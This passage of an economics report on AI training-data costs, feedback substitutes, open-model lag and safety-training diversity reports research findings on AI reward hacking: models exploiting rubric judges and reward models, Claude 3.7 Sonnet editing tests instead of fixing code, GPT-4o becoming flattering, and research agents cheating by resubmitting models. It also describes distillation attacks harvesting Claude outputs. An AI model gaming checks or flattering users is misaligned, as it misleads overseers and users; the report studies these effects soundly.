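Using books lawfully would cost far less than the settlement, though. The judge had ruled that training on the books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law, and that Anthropic could scan books it had bought. At an assumed $20 each, 480,000 books would cost $9.6 million before scanning. Other courts may disagree with the ruling, which also did not allow Anthropic to give the scans to others. Each developer would have to buy and scan its own copies, so an open project could not spread the cost as Hugging Face did with web text.

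### Public funding and shared data pools

Governments already pay for some open models. Xu and colleagues trained Apertus on a Swiss public supercomputer, and in 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to open models at the Allen Institute, each contributing about half. A public fund could also buy data and release it to everyone.

Established companies also use open data. Nvidia, for example, lists FinePDFs, a Hugging Face dataset, among the sources for one of its models. But the same saving is worth more to a small developer. Suppose a newcomer needs $50 million of data and a leader spends $1 billion. A free dataset that replaces $40 million of purchases for each would cut the newcomer's bill by 80% and the leader's by 4%.

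Lower data costs could make room for more followers. If data is half the cost of entry, cutting data costs by 80% lowers the total by 40%. In the square-root model, a market with ten firms could then support almost 13. At the frontier, the leader can spend the $40 million it saves on exclusive tasks, so the pool does little to close the gap between the leader and its followers.

A fund would achieve more by buying tasks that the open collections lack than by paying for more web text. At $1,000 a task, $50 million a year would buy 50,000 tasks, about twice the number of coding tasks DeepSeek used for V3.2. The fund could concentrate on hospital administration, accounting and other work with few public records. It would have to keep buying tasks as models improved, and it could keep some private to test any developer's models.

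However, data may not be the best use of additional public funding. Two teams trained on less data than they had available. The Olmo team stopped its last training run because it lacked computing power, and Xu and colleagues trained their 70-billion-parameter model on half the planned text to free resources for their next project.

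## Experiments with substitutes for paid human feedback

The Olmo and Apertus teams took most of their post-training examples from other companies' models instead of paying annotators to write them. Developers also commonly replace paid human feedback by having models judge answers, training on tasks that a program can grade, and collecting reactions from their own users. Model judges, automatic graders and outputs copied from other models make it much cheaper to follow the leading developers, but they replace some labor costs with computing costs. User feedback mostly helps companies that already have users.

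### Judgments by a model

In AI feedback, a model compares answers in place of a human annotator. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used this method at Anthropic to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests. They wrote 16 principles instead of collecting any human labels of harm.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes an experiment with a model that human feedback had already made helpful. The researchers gave the model requests meant to provoke bad answers, then told it to criticize each answer for harmful or illegal content and rewrite it. In one example, a user wants to break into a neighbor's wifi and the model recommends an app. The rewritten answer advises against the break-in, calling it an invasion of privacy. The researchers repeated this process with principles drawn at random and fine-tuned a new model on the rewritten answers.

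The new model then wrote two answers to each request, and another model picked the better one according to a randomly drawn principle. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The rest was ordinary RLHF, with a reward model trained on the comparisons. Crowdworkers judged the finished assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm.

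Using a model to judge harm replaced only part of the human work. The model made 182,831 comparisons about harm, but Bai and colleagues still used 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and people had written 42,496 of the requests used to provoke harmful responses. The larger saving may come when a developer changes how it wants the assistant to behave. Some versions of the assistant became preachy, and the team improved them by rewording the principles the model applied. If people had made the harm comparisons, the team might have had to pay for a new set.

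*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared human and AI feedback directly. The Google team trained one reward model on human labels and another on a model's labels, used each to train a copy of the same small language model, and had people evaluate the results.

| Result, according to human evaluators | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
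| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimate that a label costs $0.67 from a person and $0.06 from a model. At those prices, labeling the comparisons about harm in *Constitutional AI* would cost about $122,000 with people and $11,000 with a model. The judge also didn't have to be stronger than the model being trained. When the two were the same size, evaluators still preferred the new summaries 68% of the time, so a newcomer can get some of the benefit without access to a leader's model.

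The price gap has since widened. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs $1 to more than $10 in 2026, while one from a model costs less than a cent. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a few human examples and many artificial ones.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and artificial data in *Human or Synthetic?*, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They assumed $1.30 per human example and calculated one to two cents per artificial one, so $100 bought 76 human examples or roughly 9,800 artificial ones for training a helpful assistant. With artificial data, the models made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars of spending. Human data became competitive only at $13,000, when it beat the best artificial result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never did so on summaries.

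The scores came from another model, which may have favored the artificial data. Banerjee and colleagues compared this scoring model with two people on 50 comparisons per task, and it agreed with each person about as often as the two people agreed with each other. The agreement is reassuring about random errors, but a sample that small can't rule out mistakes that the scoring model shares with the model that labeled the training data.

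### Where model judges fail

Model judges often make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had several models make 5,003 judgments of whether or how well a piece of work met one criterion, and compared them with human ratings. One of the judges was Jev, a cheap model that returns probabilities without written reasoning. On Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the other judges' verdicts matched its answer. If the errors had been independent, only about half would have matched.

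A second model is therefore a poor check on the first model's judgments. Jev's judgments cost about six cents in total, and those of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most expensive of the main judges, cost about $20. Model judges are cheap, but a developer still has to pay people to find out where they are wrong.

Agreement with people on average can also hide errors. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decisions, a DeepSeek model gave scores that correlated strongly with human scores, but it overrated the best models, underrated the worst and missed the range of human opinion. Its scores would still rank the models well, but they would mislead a developer that wanted to know how much its model had improved or how many people would object to an answer. Judging research is harder still. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton found that the best model agreed with experts on 60% of pairs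 of AI safety proposals, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

A judge's errors do more damage in training, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever the judge wrongly accepts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) studies training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. If a criterion requires a medical answer to give both a drug's dose and its main side effect, but the judge gives credit for the dose alone, the model gets no extra reward for mentioning the side effect. About a third of the errors classified in the paper involved giving credit for an answer that met only part of a criterion.

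In one experiment, researchers trained a model on medical questions with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and checked its verdicts with three much stronger models. Among the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit, all three rejected the judge's verdict on 39% early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate and more expensive judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

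Even the better judge could not make up for a poor rubric. When strong models compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the model's answers from before training. Its answers after training were more complete but less accurate and less concise, because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included.

Mahmoud and colleagues work at Scale AI, which benefits if developers distrust model judges. But *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar pattern. It compared the judge used in training with one that cost 20 times as much. The training judge's scores kept rising, while the expensive judge's scores peaked and then fell, by 22 points on one set of research questions. Developers that can afford to run the better judge more often will notice sooner that training has gone wrong.

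AI feedback thus favors small developers at the start and well-funded ones later. Lambert similarly advises developers to try AI feedback first and expect to add human feedback as their operations grow.

### Rewards that a program can check

A program can grade some answers without a human or a model judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes training a model with this kind of grading. The team started with its V3 model, which had received only general training, and gave it problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. A program compared the final answer with a reference answer, or ran the code on test cases, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. A second reward encouraged the model to lay out its reasoning in the required format.

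DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without showing it examples of how to reason, and its score on the AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its output often mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek used additional examples and rewards to train a more usable version, R1.

DeepSeek published the computing costs, assuming $2 per chip per hour.

| Stage | Cost |
|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | $202,000 |
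| Creating examples for fine-tuning | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | $82,000 |
| Total | $294,000 |

R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Each attempt cost about four cents, including the training, far less than a person would charge to read it.

The $294,000 leaves out most of the costs a newcomer would face. It excludes salaries, the collection of problems, earlier experiments on a smaller model and the training of V3, which cost an estimated $5.6 million according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models. MiniMax-M1 and the last stage of Olmo's training required sums similar to the $294,000 for reinforcement learning alone. A startup that can download a strong base model for free could afford such sums, but they are weak evidence of what the leading developers spend.

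Human annotators still rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style and checked the output of a model that imitated their versions. No program could grade answers to ordinary requests, such as creative writing, so the team trained a reward model on 66,000 comparisons made by V3. They used it only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because the model being trained learned to exploit it. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

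### The people behind automatic graders

Someone has to supply an automatic grader with a correct answer or a reliable test. The DeepSeek team left out mathematical proofs because it had no easy way to check them. Many of its programming problems came from contest websites that don't publish their test cases, so it had a model write programs to generate test cases. The team discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, then selected those that exposed faults in known incorrect solutions.

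This worked because thousands of programmers had already submitted right and wrong solutions. Office work has no such public archive, so a developer has to pay someone to define a correct result and to anticipate how the model might get credit without producing one.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, gives examples of models exploiting loopholes in their rewards. Engineers rewarded a robot arm for raising the bottom face of a red block, hoping it would stack the block on a blue one, but the arm flipped the block upside down. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests for a program instead of fixing the program. Patel and AJ write that designers often discover a loophole only after the model has found it.

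Developers reportedly hire people with doctorates to write hard questions and the rubrics for judging answers. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark for AI models, OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write rubrics. Even small datasets can take a lot of work. Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 questions in one stage of training Qwen 3, but each had to be new to the model and difficult but not beyond its ability. Finding them required running the model many times.

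Automatic grading still requires expert labor, but experts build the grader once instead of judging every answer, so the cost is fixed rather than rising with each attempt. Small developers gain most in mathematics and coding, where good graders are free.

### Copying a stronger model

Distillation can save a follower even more, because the stronger model supplies worked solutions as well as grades. DeepSeek used R1's training pipeline to produce about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on them. Creating the examples took about $10,000 of computing, a little over a cent each, though the team reused some from V3. Paying people to spend an hour on each example would have cost $48 million at $60 an hour, the median advertised rate for coding work.

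DeepSeek released R1 under a license that lets anyone use the model and its outputs. Companies that don't release their models usually sell access to them but may restrict what customers do with the outputs, as OpenAI does.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaking its terms of service by collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax collected over 13 million, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. Most requests concerned coding, the use of software tools and reasoning. DeepSeek also used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against rubrics.

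The savings could be very large. All 16 million exchanges would have cost $1.2 million if each produced 5,000 tokens, about the average length of R1's examples, at $15 per million tokens, the price of xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. Long inputs could multiply that several times, but the same number of expert answers at $50 each would cost $800 million.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and its post uses the episode to defend US restrictions on chip exports to China. Anthropic says it identified the three developers with high confidence, but it published only a summary of its evidence. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much they improved the developers' models. In Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation within a long-running debate over what separates fraud from standard practice.

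Anthropic says that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. Even if the total is too high, copying that starts this quickly shortens the lead a company can gain from exclusive data.

### The limits of imitation

A follower that only copies answers soon stops benefiting from more of them. In the experiments by Banerjee and colleagues, a single model with 8 billion parameters wrote all the artificial answers. Raising the budget to $1,000 bought more of these answers, but Olmo 3's success rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79%, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues think the quality of the artificial data limited performance. A better source would probably have raised that limit.

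The stronger model's answers also don't include the tasks and graders used to train it. A follower can partly replace the graders by using the stronger model as a judge, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did. The follower's model then learns from its own attempts and may find solutions that the judge would not have written, but it may also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as in the rubric experiments.

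Bans on distillation affect developers unequally. The leaders routinely distill their own large models into cheaper versions, which Anthropic calls a legitimate practice. A newcomer has no large model of its own, so if it obeys the bans it must use open-weight models or pay for data. A rival that ignores the bans avoids that expense. Enforcing them would remove the rival's advantage, but it would also protect the leaders' investment in data and make it harder for others to catch up.

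### Users' ratings and corrections

A company with a popular product gets some feedback for free. Users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, rephrase a request that failed, or correct the answer. Coding tools collect particularly useful signals. When a programmer accepts a suggestion and then rewrites part of it, the tool's developer gets both the model's mistake and an expert's correction, and later tests may show whether the corrected code works. Cursor builds training tasks from this kind of material.

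A newcomer can replace user ratings, the simplest of these signals, fairly cheaply. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's million daily users each rate one answer, for a total of 10,000 ratings a day. A year's worth would cost $4.7 million from annotators at $1.30 each, or $36,500 from a model judge at one cent each. Records of long tasks are harder to replace, because an annotator who spends an hour in a copy of an office program doesn't face the problems that a real customer brings.

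Patel and AJ consider data on user behavior the most important dataset. They say a startup with its own users could train a specialized model on this data without a large computing budget for generating artificial data. They don't measure the benefit, and Korinek and Vipra doubt that user data is the main source of quality gains. If Patel and AJ are right, the advantage goes to companies with a product that people use for real work, including some much smaller than OpenAI. New developers of general-purpose models would be at the greatest disadvantage because they have no product yet.

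However, signals from ordinary behavior can make a model worse. One of the human datasets that Banerjee and colleagues tested is based on Reddit scores. It counts a comment as better than an earlier one on the same post if it got a higher score. In all three model families, models did worse after training on this data than before. Reddit users vote for jokes and for comments they happen to see, and the comments don't resemble an assistant's answers. By contrast, data from annotators who followed written guidelines kept improving the models as the budget grew.

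OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of its release because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. Patel and AJ attribute this partly to reinforcement learning on users' preferences. People may rate an answer highly because it praises their plan, and a model trained on millions of such ratings learns to give praise.

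More ratings of the same kind would not have revealed the problem, because flattering answers received higher ratings. A developer needs a separate measure, such as evaluations by paid testers who know what a good answer should contain. Having many users therefore reduces the need for paid judgments but does not eliminate it.

### Which developers gain

AI feedback, automatic graders and distillation lower the barrier to entry. A startup can download a base model, train it on checkable problems for a few hundred thousand dollars, and use another model to grade its answers to the rest. User feedback raises the barrier, at least for products that compete for the same customers, because the established company gets free data that a newcomer has to buy or imitate. Bans on distillation also raise it if developers can enforce them.

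Model judges are the clearest case of costs moving from people to computing. If DeepSeek had used one to grade R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts on ten criteria each, the grading would have cost about $218,000 at the price of the Gemini judge in the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, which was about 0.4 cents per verdict. That is more than the $202,000 cost of the whole training run. Human graders would have cost over $50 million at $1 per verdict, so a follower still saves a great deal by using a model judge. But a richer competitor can afford a stronger judge and more checks on it.

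Leading AI developers gain less from these substitutes because they have no better model to copy and have already used many of the problems with ready-made answers. They still need experts to write harder tasks and to find the mistakes that AI judges share.

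## Entry by new developers and the gap behind the leaders

There is no clear evidence that rising data costs are keeping newcomers out. Such an effect should have reduced the number of capable developers since 2023 or widened the gap between leaders and followers, and neither has clearly happened. OpenAI's planned data budget doubled between 2024 and 2025, yet new companies kept releasing models only months behind the best. Sales remain concentrated, however, and no newcomer has taken the lead.

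### Measuring the lag

According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model, and the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. Raschka used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, because it puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he found the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score and counted the days since the closed model had reached that level.

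Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next open release, so the lag on the day a model's weights came out is better for comparing years.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
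|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

The gap did not widen steadily across these five releases. Moonshot was closer than the table shows, because it began selling access to K3.1 Pro on October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out. But Raschka notes that the leaders may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

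The lag is longer on some kinds of work. Epoch AI has a cybersecurity version of its index, which combines many tests into one score. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about the same on it as the closed leaders had six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two earlier models and put them four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

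Public tests probably make followers look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions or concentrated on the skills that well-known tests measure. Either way, a lag of three months is probably too low an estimate for work that no public test covers.

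Even the direction of the trend depends on the measure. The same analysis finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and finds that the gap peaked at almost ten months in December 2024, then shrank to 2–3.5 months. On Epoch AI's general index, the average lag was three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026.

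The same lag in months also means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. At that pace, a developer three months behind trails by about as much capability as one six months behind did before.

### More developers, few large sellers

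*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline of key open-weight releases. Only Meta and Mistral appear in 2023. DeepSeek joins them in 2024, followed in 2025 by Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai and OpenAI. Amazon's Ergo came later. Moonshot and DeepSeek were founded in 2023, so they took three years or less to narrow their gap behind the leaders to months.

All of the timeline's 2026 entries through August come from Z.ai and Moonshot. That could be an early sign that the field is narrowing, but one researcher selected the entries, and a developer can drop off the timeline without leaving the market. DeepSeek, for example, released its V4 models in 2026.

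Some startups stopped trying to build leading general-purpose models. Inflection did so after Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024, and Character.AI did so after Google hired its founders that August. xAI became part of SpaceX but still develops models. These cases don't show that data costs drove anyone out, since all three companies also faced enormous computing bills.

Fewer companies compete at the top of the field. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October 2026, and that a Google model was close behind. All three companies were developing language models before 2023.

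No public source gives complete market shares for model sales, but the revenue of the two largest independent developers allows a rough estimate. In 2025, OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion and Anthropic's was nearly $4.6 billion. If the two companies made 80% of all sales, their shares alone would give a Herfindahl–Hirschman index of about 3,900, more than twice the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. If they made only half, their shares would contribute about 1,500, and the total would depend on how the other half was divided.

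A company can move up quickly even in a market with concentrated sales. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). However, Anthropic was already well established.

Many good models can coexist with a few large sellers because a small lead can be worth a lot to a customer. Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A programming task that takes 200,000 output tokens therefore costs $2 with Kimi and $4 with Opus, ignoring input. If a programmer paid $60 an hour needs an hour to fix each failure, Opus is the better buy once its failure rate is 3.4 percentage points lower. Kimi is still cheaper for routine jobs that both models always complete.

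Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, describes the same division. Open-weight models greatly reduce the cost of a task once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Lambert counts about four substantial sellers of closed models and far more developers of open ones, but finds that users of open models also mostly use a few of them. Open models are free to download, so high prices can't explain why the rest have fewer users.

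### Whether followers skip the experiments

If a follower can learn from the leaders which methods work and avoid repeating their failures, it should spend a larger share of its R&D compute than they do on the final training runs that produce its released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, tested this with figures that MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed when they went public in Hong Kong, and compared the two companies with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

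| Developer and period | Research computing | Share for final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai hardly differs from OpenAI. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo models reduces the share to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high, since its total leaves out computing on hardware it owns.

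Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion about catching up because they have only three companies and the ranges are so wide. The share is also an imperfect test of whether followers skip experiments, since a follower that skips most of a leader's experiments can still have a similar share if it also trains much cheaper models. OpenAI spent 24 times as much as Z.ai on everything other than final runs, and 18 times as much on final runs.

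Besides exploration, "everything else" includes the computing used to generate synthetic training data, so part of what a developer spends on data is counted as computing.

### Compute, talent and distribution

Amazon can afford any dataset that vendors sell, yet its model Ergo was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Meta bought nearly half of Scale, offered researchers very high pay and, by Epoch AI's estimate, owned about 10% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but in May 2026 it was still trying to catch up. A shortage of money for data can't explain why either company trailed. They may have started serious work later, organized it less well or lacked knowledge that their rivals' staff had.

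Computing power doesn't fully explain how developers rank either. About 72% of the computing power added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Chinese developers nevertheless make the best open-weight models, although they can also rent chips abroad. xAI had the equivalent of 600,000 to 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, then agreed to rent a data center with about 300,000 of them to Anthropic. Those chips were apparently worth more to Anthropic than to xAI.

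Computing power limits what a follower can sell. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its capacity. The newcomer had a model that customers wanted but too few chips to serve them, and more training data would not have fixed that shortage.

This limit could tighten. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, their share would reach about 80% within five years. Epoch AI offers this as a simple illustration, but it shows how the industry could become more concentrated even if all training data were free.

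Distribution also favors established companies. Microsoft and Amazon sell OpenAI's models to their own cloud customers, so OpenAI reaches businesses that a new developer would have to win one at a time. More customers can mean more data, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies training directly on users' feedback as a way for closed developers to pull ahead. An advantage that came from distribution would then appear to come from data.

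### How much algorithmic progress is better data

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that much of the recent growth in models' capabilities came from better algorithms and not only from more computing (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their figures.

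The limit of 10^26 operations includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*. A commenter there adds that the statement covers most of the models, so the strongest may have used more. At the chip speeds and prices Denain and Wu assume, 10^26 operations would cost roughly $120 million to $560 million. A well-funded newcomer that already knew what to train and how could pay that once.

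A new developer would need to know, among other things, how to choose data, because "algorithmic progress" usually covers more than algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as any change that lets a developer reach the same capability with less computing, such as filtering training data. A dataset that cuts the necessary computing by 20% therefore counts as a 1.25-fold gain in software. He and colleagues use the same saving to set the price of a dataset. A study of progress can therefore classify an improvement as algorithmic when a study of data markets would classify it as a purchase.

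How easily a newcomer can catch up depends partly on whether a leading developer's gain came from a training method or from data. A newcomer can read about a method or hire someone who knows it, and then use it without further payment. If the gain came from 50,000 tasks that experts wrote for one developer, a newcomer has to pay for similar tasks or copy the resulting model.

The gains from post-training are large. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, leaves out reinforcement learning. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. If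 these scores are on Epoch AI's index, as their size suggests, the 22-point difference is nearly three times the average gap of eight points between open and closed models in early 2026.

OpenAI needed a training method, tasks, graders and computing to get those 22 points, and no public figures show how much each contributed. DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed that the method can achieve a great deal with inexpensive math problems, but performance on office work may depend more on the tasks. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) suggests that better data may improve performance on practical tasks much more than it lowers loss, but this is a guess.

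Measures of loss can't separate the effects of data and algorithms either. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI measured the loss on its own software code. A better algorithm would lower that loss, but so would training on more or better code.

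Some algorithmic improvements also help more in larger training runs. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 6 in small runs and 28 in runs 100 times as large, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. Developers with more chips will therefore gain more from such improvements, even when the research is available to everyone.

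Finding new algorithms takes computing too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

With the same staff and a quarter of the computing power, a developer would make about 54% as much progress. The formula doesn't include data, so if a developer improved its models by buying better tasks, an analyst using the formula would credit the gain to the developer's researchers or chips.

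### Isolating the effect of data costs

The record of entry covers only companies that tried, so it leaves out founders who saw the likely data bill and chose another business. It also can't show how many more developers there would be if data were free. Data budgets grew alongside computing budgets, revenue and investment, and growth in any of those three could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of data costs. Newcomers may have kept up partly by training on the leaders' outputs, in which case they benefited from the leaders' spending on data.

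To isolate the effect of data costs, a researcher would need similar developers that suddenly faced different prices only for data. A US ban on data vendors' sales to Chinese developers, which some politicians want, would come close to creating these conditions. The researcher could then compare office work, where developers depend on paid experts, with mathematics, where many good problems are free.

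Suppose that in the year after a ban, the Chinese developers' lag grew from six months to ten in office work and from three to four in mathematics. The lag would have grown by three months more in office work than in mathematics. Some of that difference might have arisen without the ban, so the researcher would also check American open-weight developers, which could still buy from the vendors. If their lag grew by one month more in office work than in mathematics, the estimated effect of the ban would be two months.

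Even this comparison would understate the importance of data if Chinese developers stocked up before the ban, turned to Chinese vendors such as UniPat, or copied more from American models. It could overstate the importance of data if new limits on chips came in the same year and office tasks took more computing than mathematics. The tests would also have to be private.

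## Evidence on the diversity of safety training

Safety diversity is the variety of values, methods and teams behind the safety training of widely used models. The number of developers is a poor measure of it, because twenty companies could sell capable models that all share the same blind spots. The argument that data costs reduce safety diversity has three steps: human feedback costs so much that few developers can do their own safety training, those few buy from the same vendors, and their models then come to share values and blind spots.

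The first step of the argument is getting weaker as safety training gets cheaper. The second is partly true, since one vendor, Mercor, serves OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On the third, models resemble one another, but nobody has shown that shared vendors are the cause.

### The cost of safety training

Asking a varied group of people what they want from a model costs little by the standards of AI development, and AI feedback costs even less. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, paid 1,500 participants £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. That comes to about £15,750, excluding recruitment fees and the researchers' time.

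Automation could lower the cost further. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train ten failures out of small open-weight models. The failures included deception, caving to a user's mistaken belief, and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and scored it on three to five public tests. They repeated this for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy a stronger model's answers or train on the test questions, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

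For all ten failures, the top method improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains also held in models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced researchers had also submitted ideas, and the agents' best method beat the best human one each time. But the researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

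An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid the researchers. For each failure, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960. Training 150 versions of a model for half an hour each would take 75 chip-hours, or $300 at an assumed $4 an hour. A small developer could work on all ten failures for about $13,000, plus the cost of running the tests.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, as the researcher. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released version. The winning method used only about 2,400 examples. Meta had used over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2, which would cost about $1.8 million at $1.30 each. But this comparison overstates the saving, because the early version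 had already received some alignment training and the 2,400 examples addressed only the ten failures.

Chen and colleagues also note that their methods need a failure that someone has already noticed and can measure, and that public tests are only a rough guide to how a model behaves in use. They did not check whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they say the training may have harmed abilities they didn't measure. They caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

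Cheaper safety training would let more developers do their own, but it might not make their methods more varied. The agents usually settled on one approach to each failure, following the dominant literature. Against power seeking, for example, 95% of their methods trained the model on comparisons between better and worse answers. If every small developer used the same agent, their safety training could end up much the same.

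### Whose judgments train the models

Developers trained early assistants on feedback from very few people. Ouyang and colleagues recruited their 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024). For an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that the 21 annotators who answered a survey were more likely to be White and American. These groups are now mainly of historical interest, since vendors recruit thousands of people.

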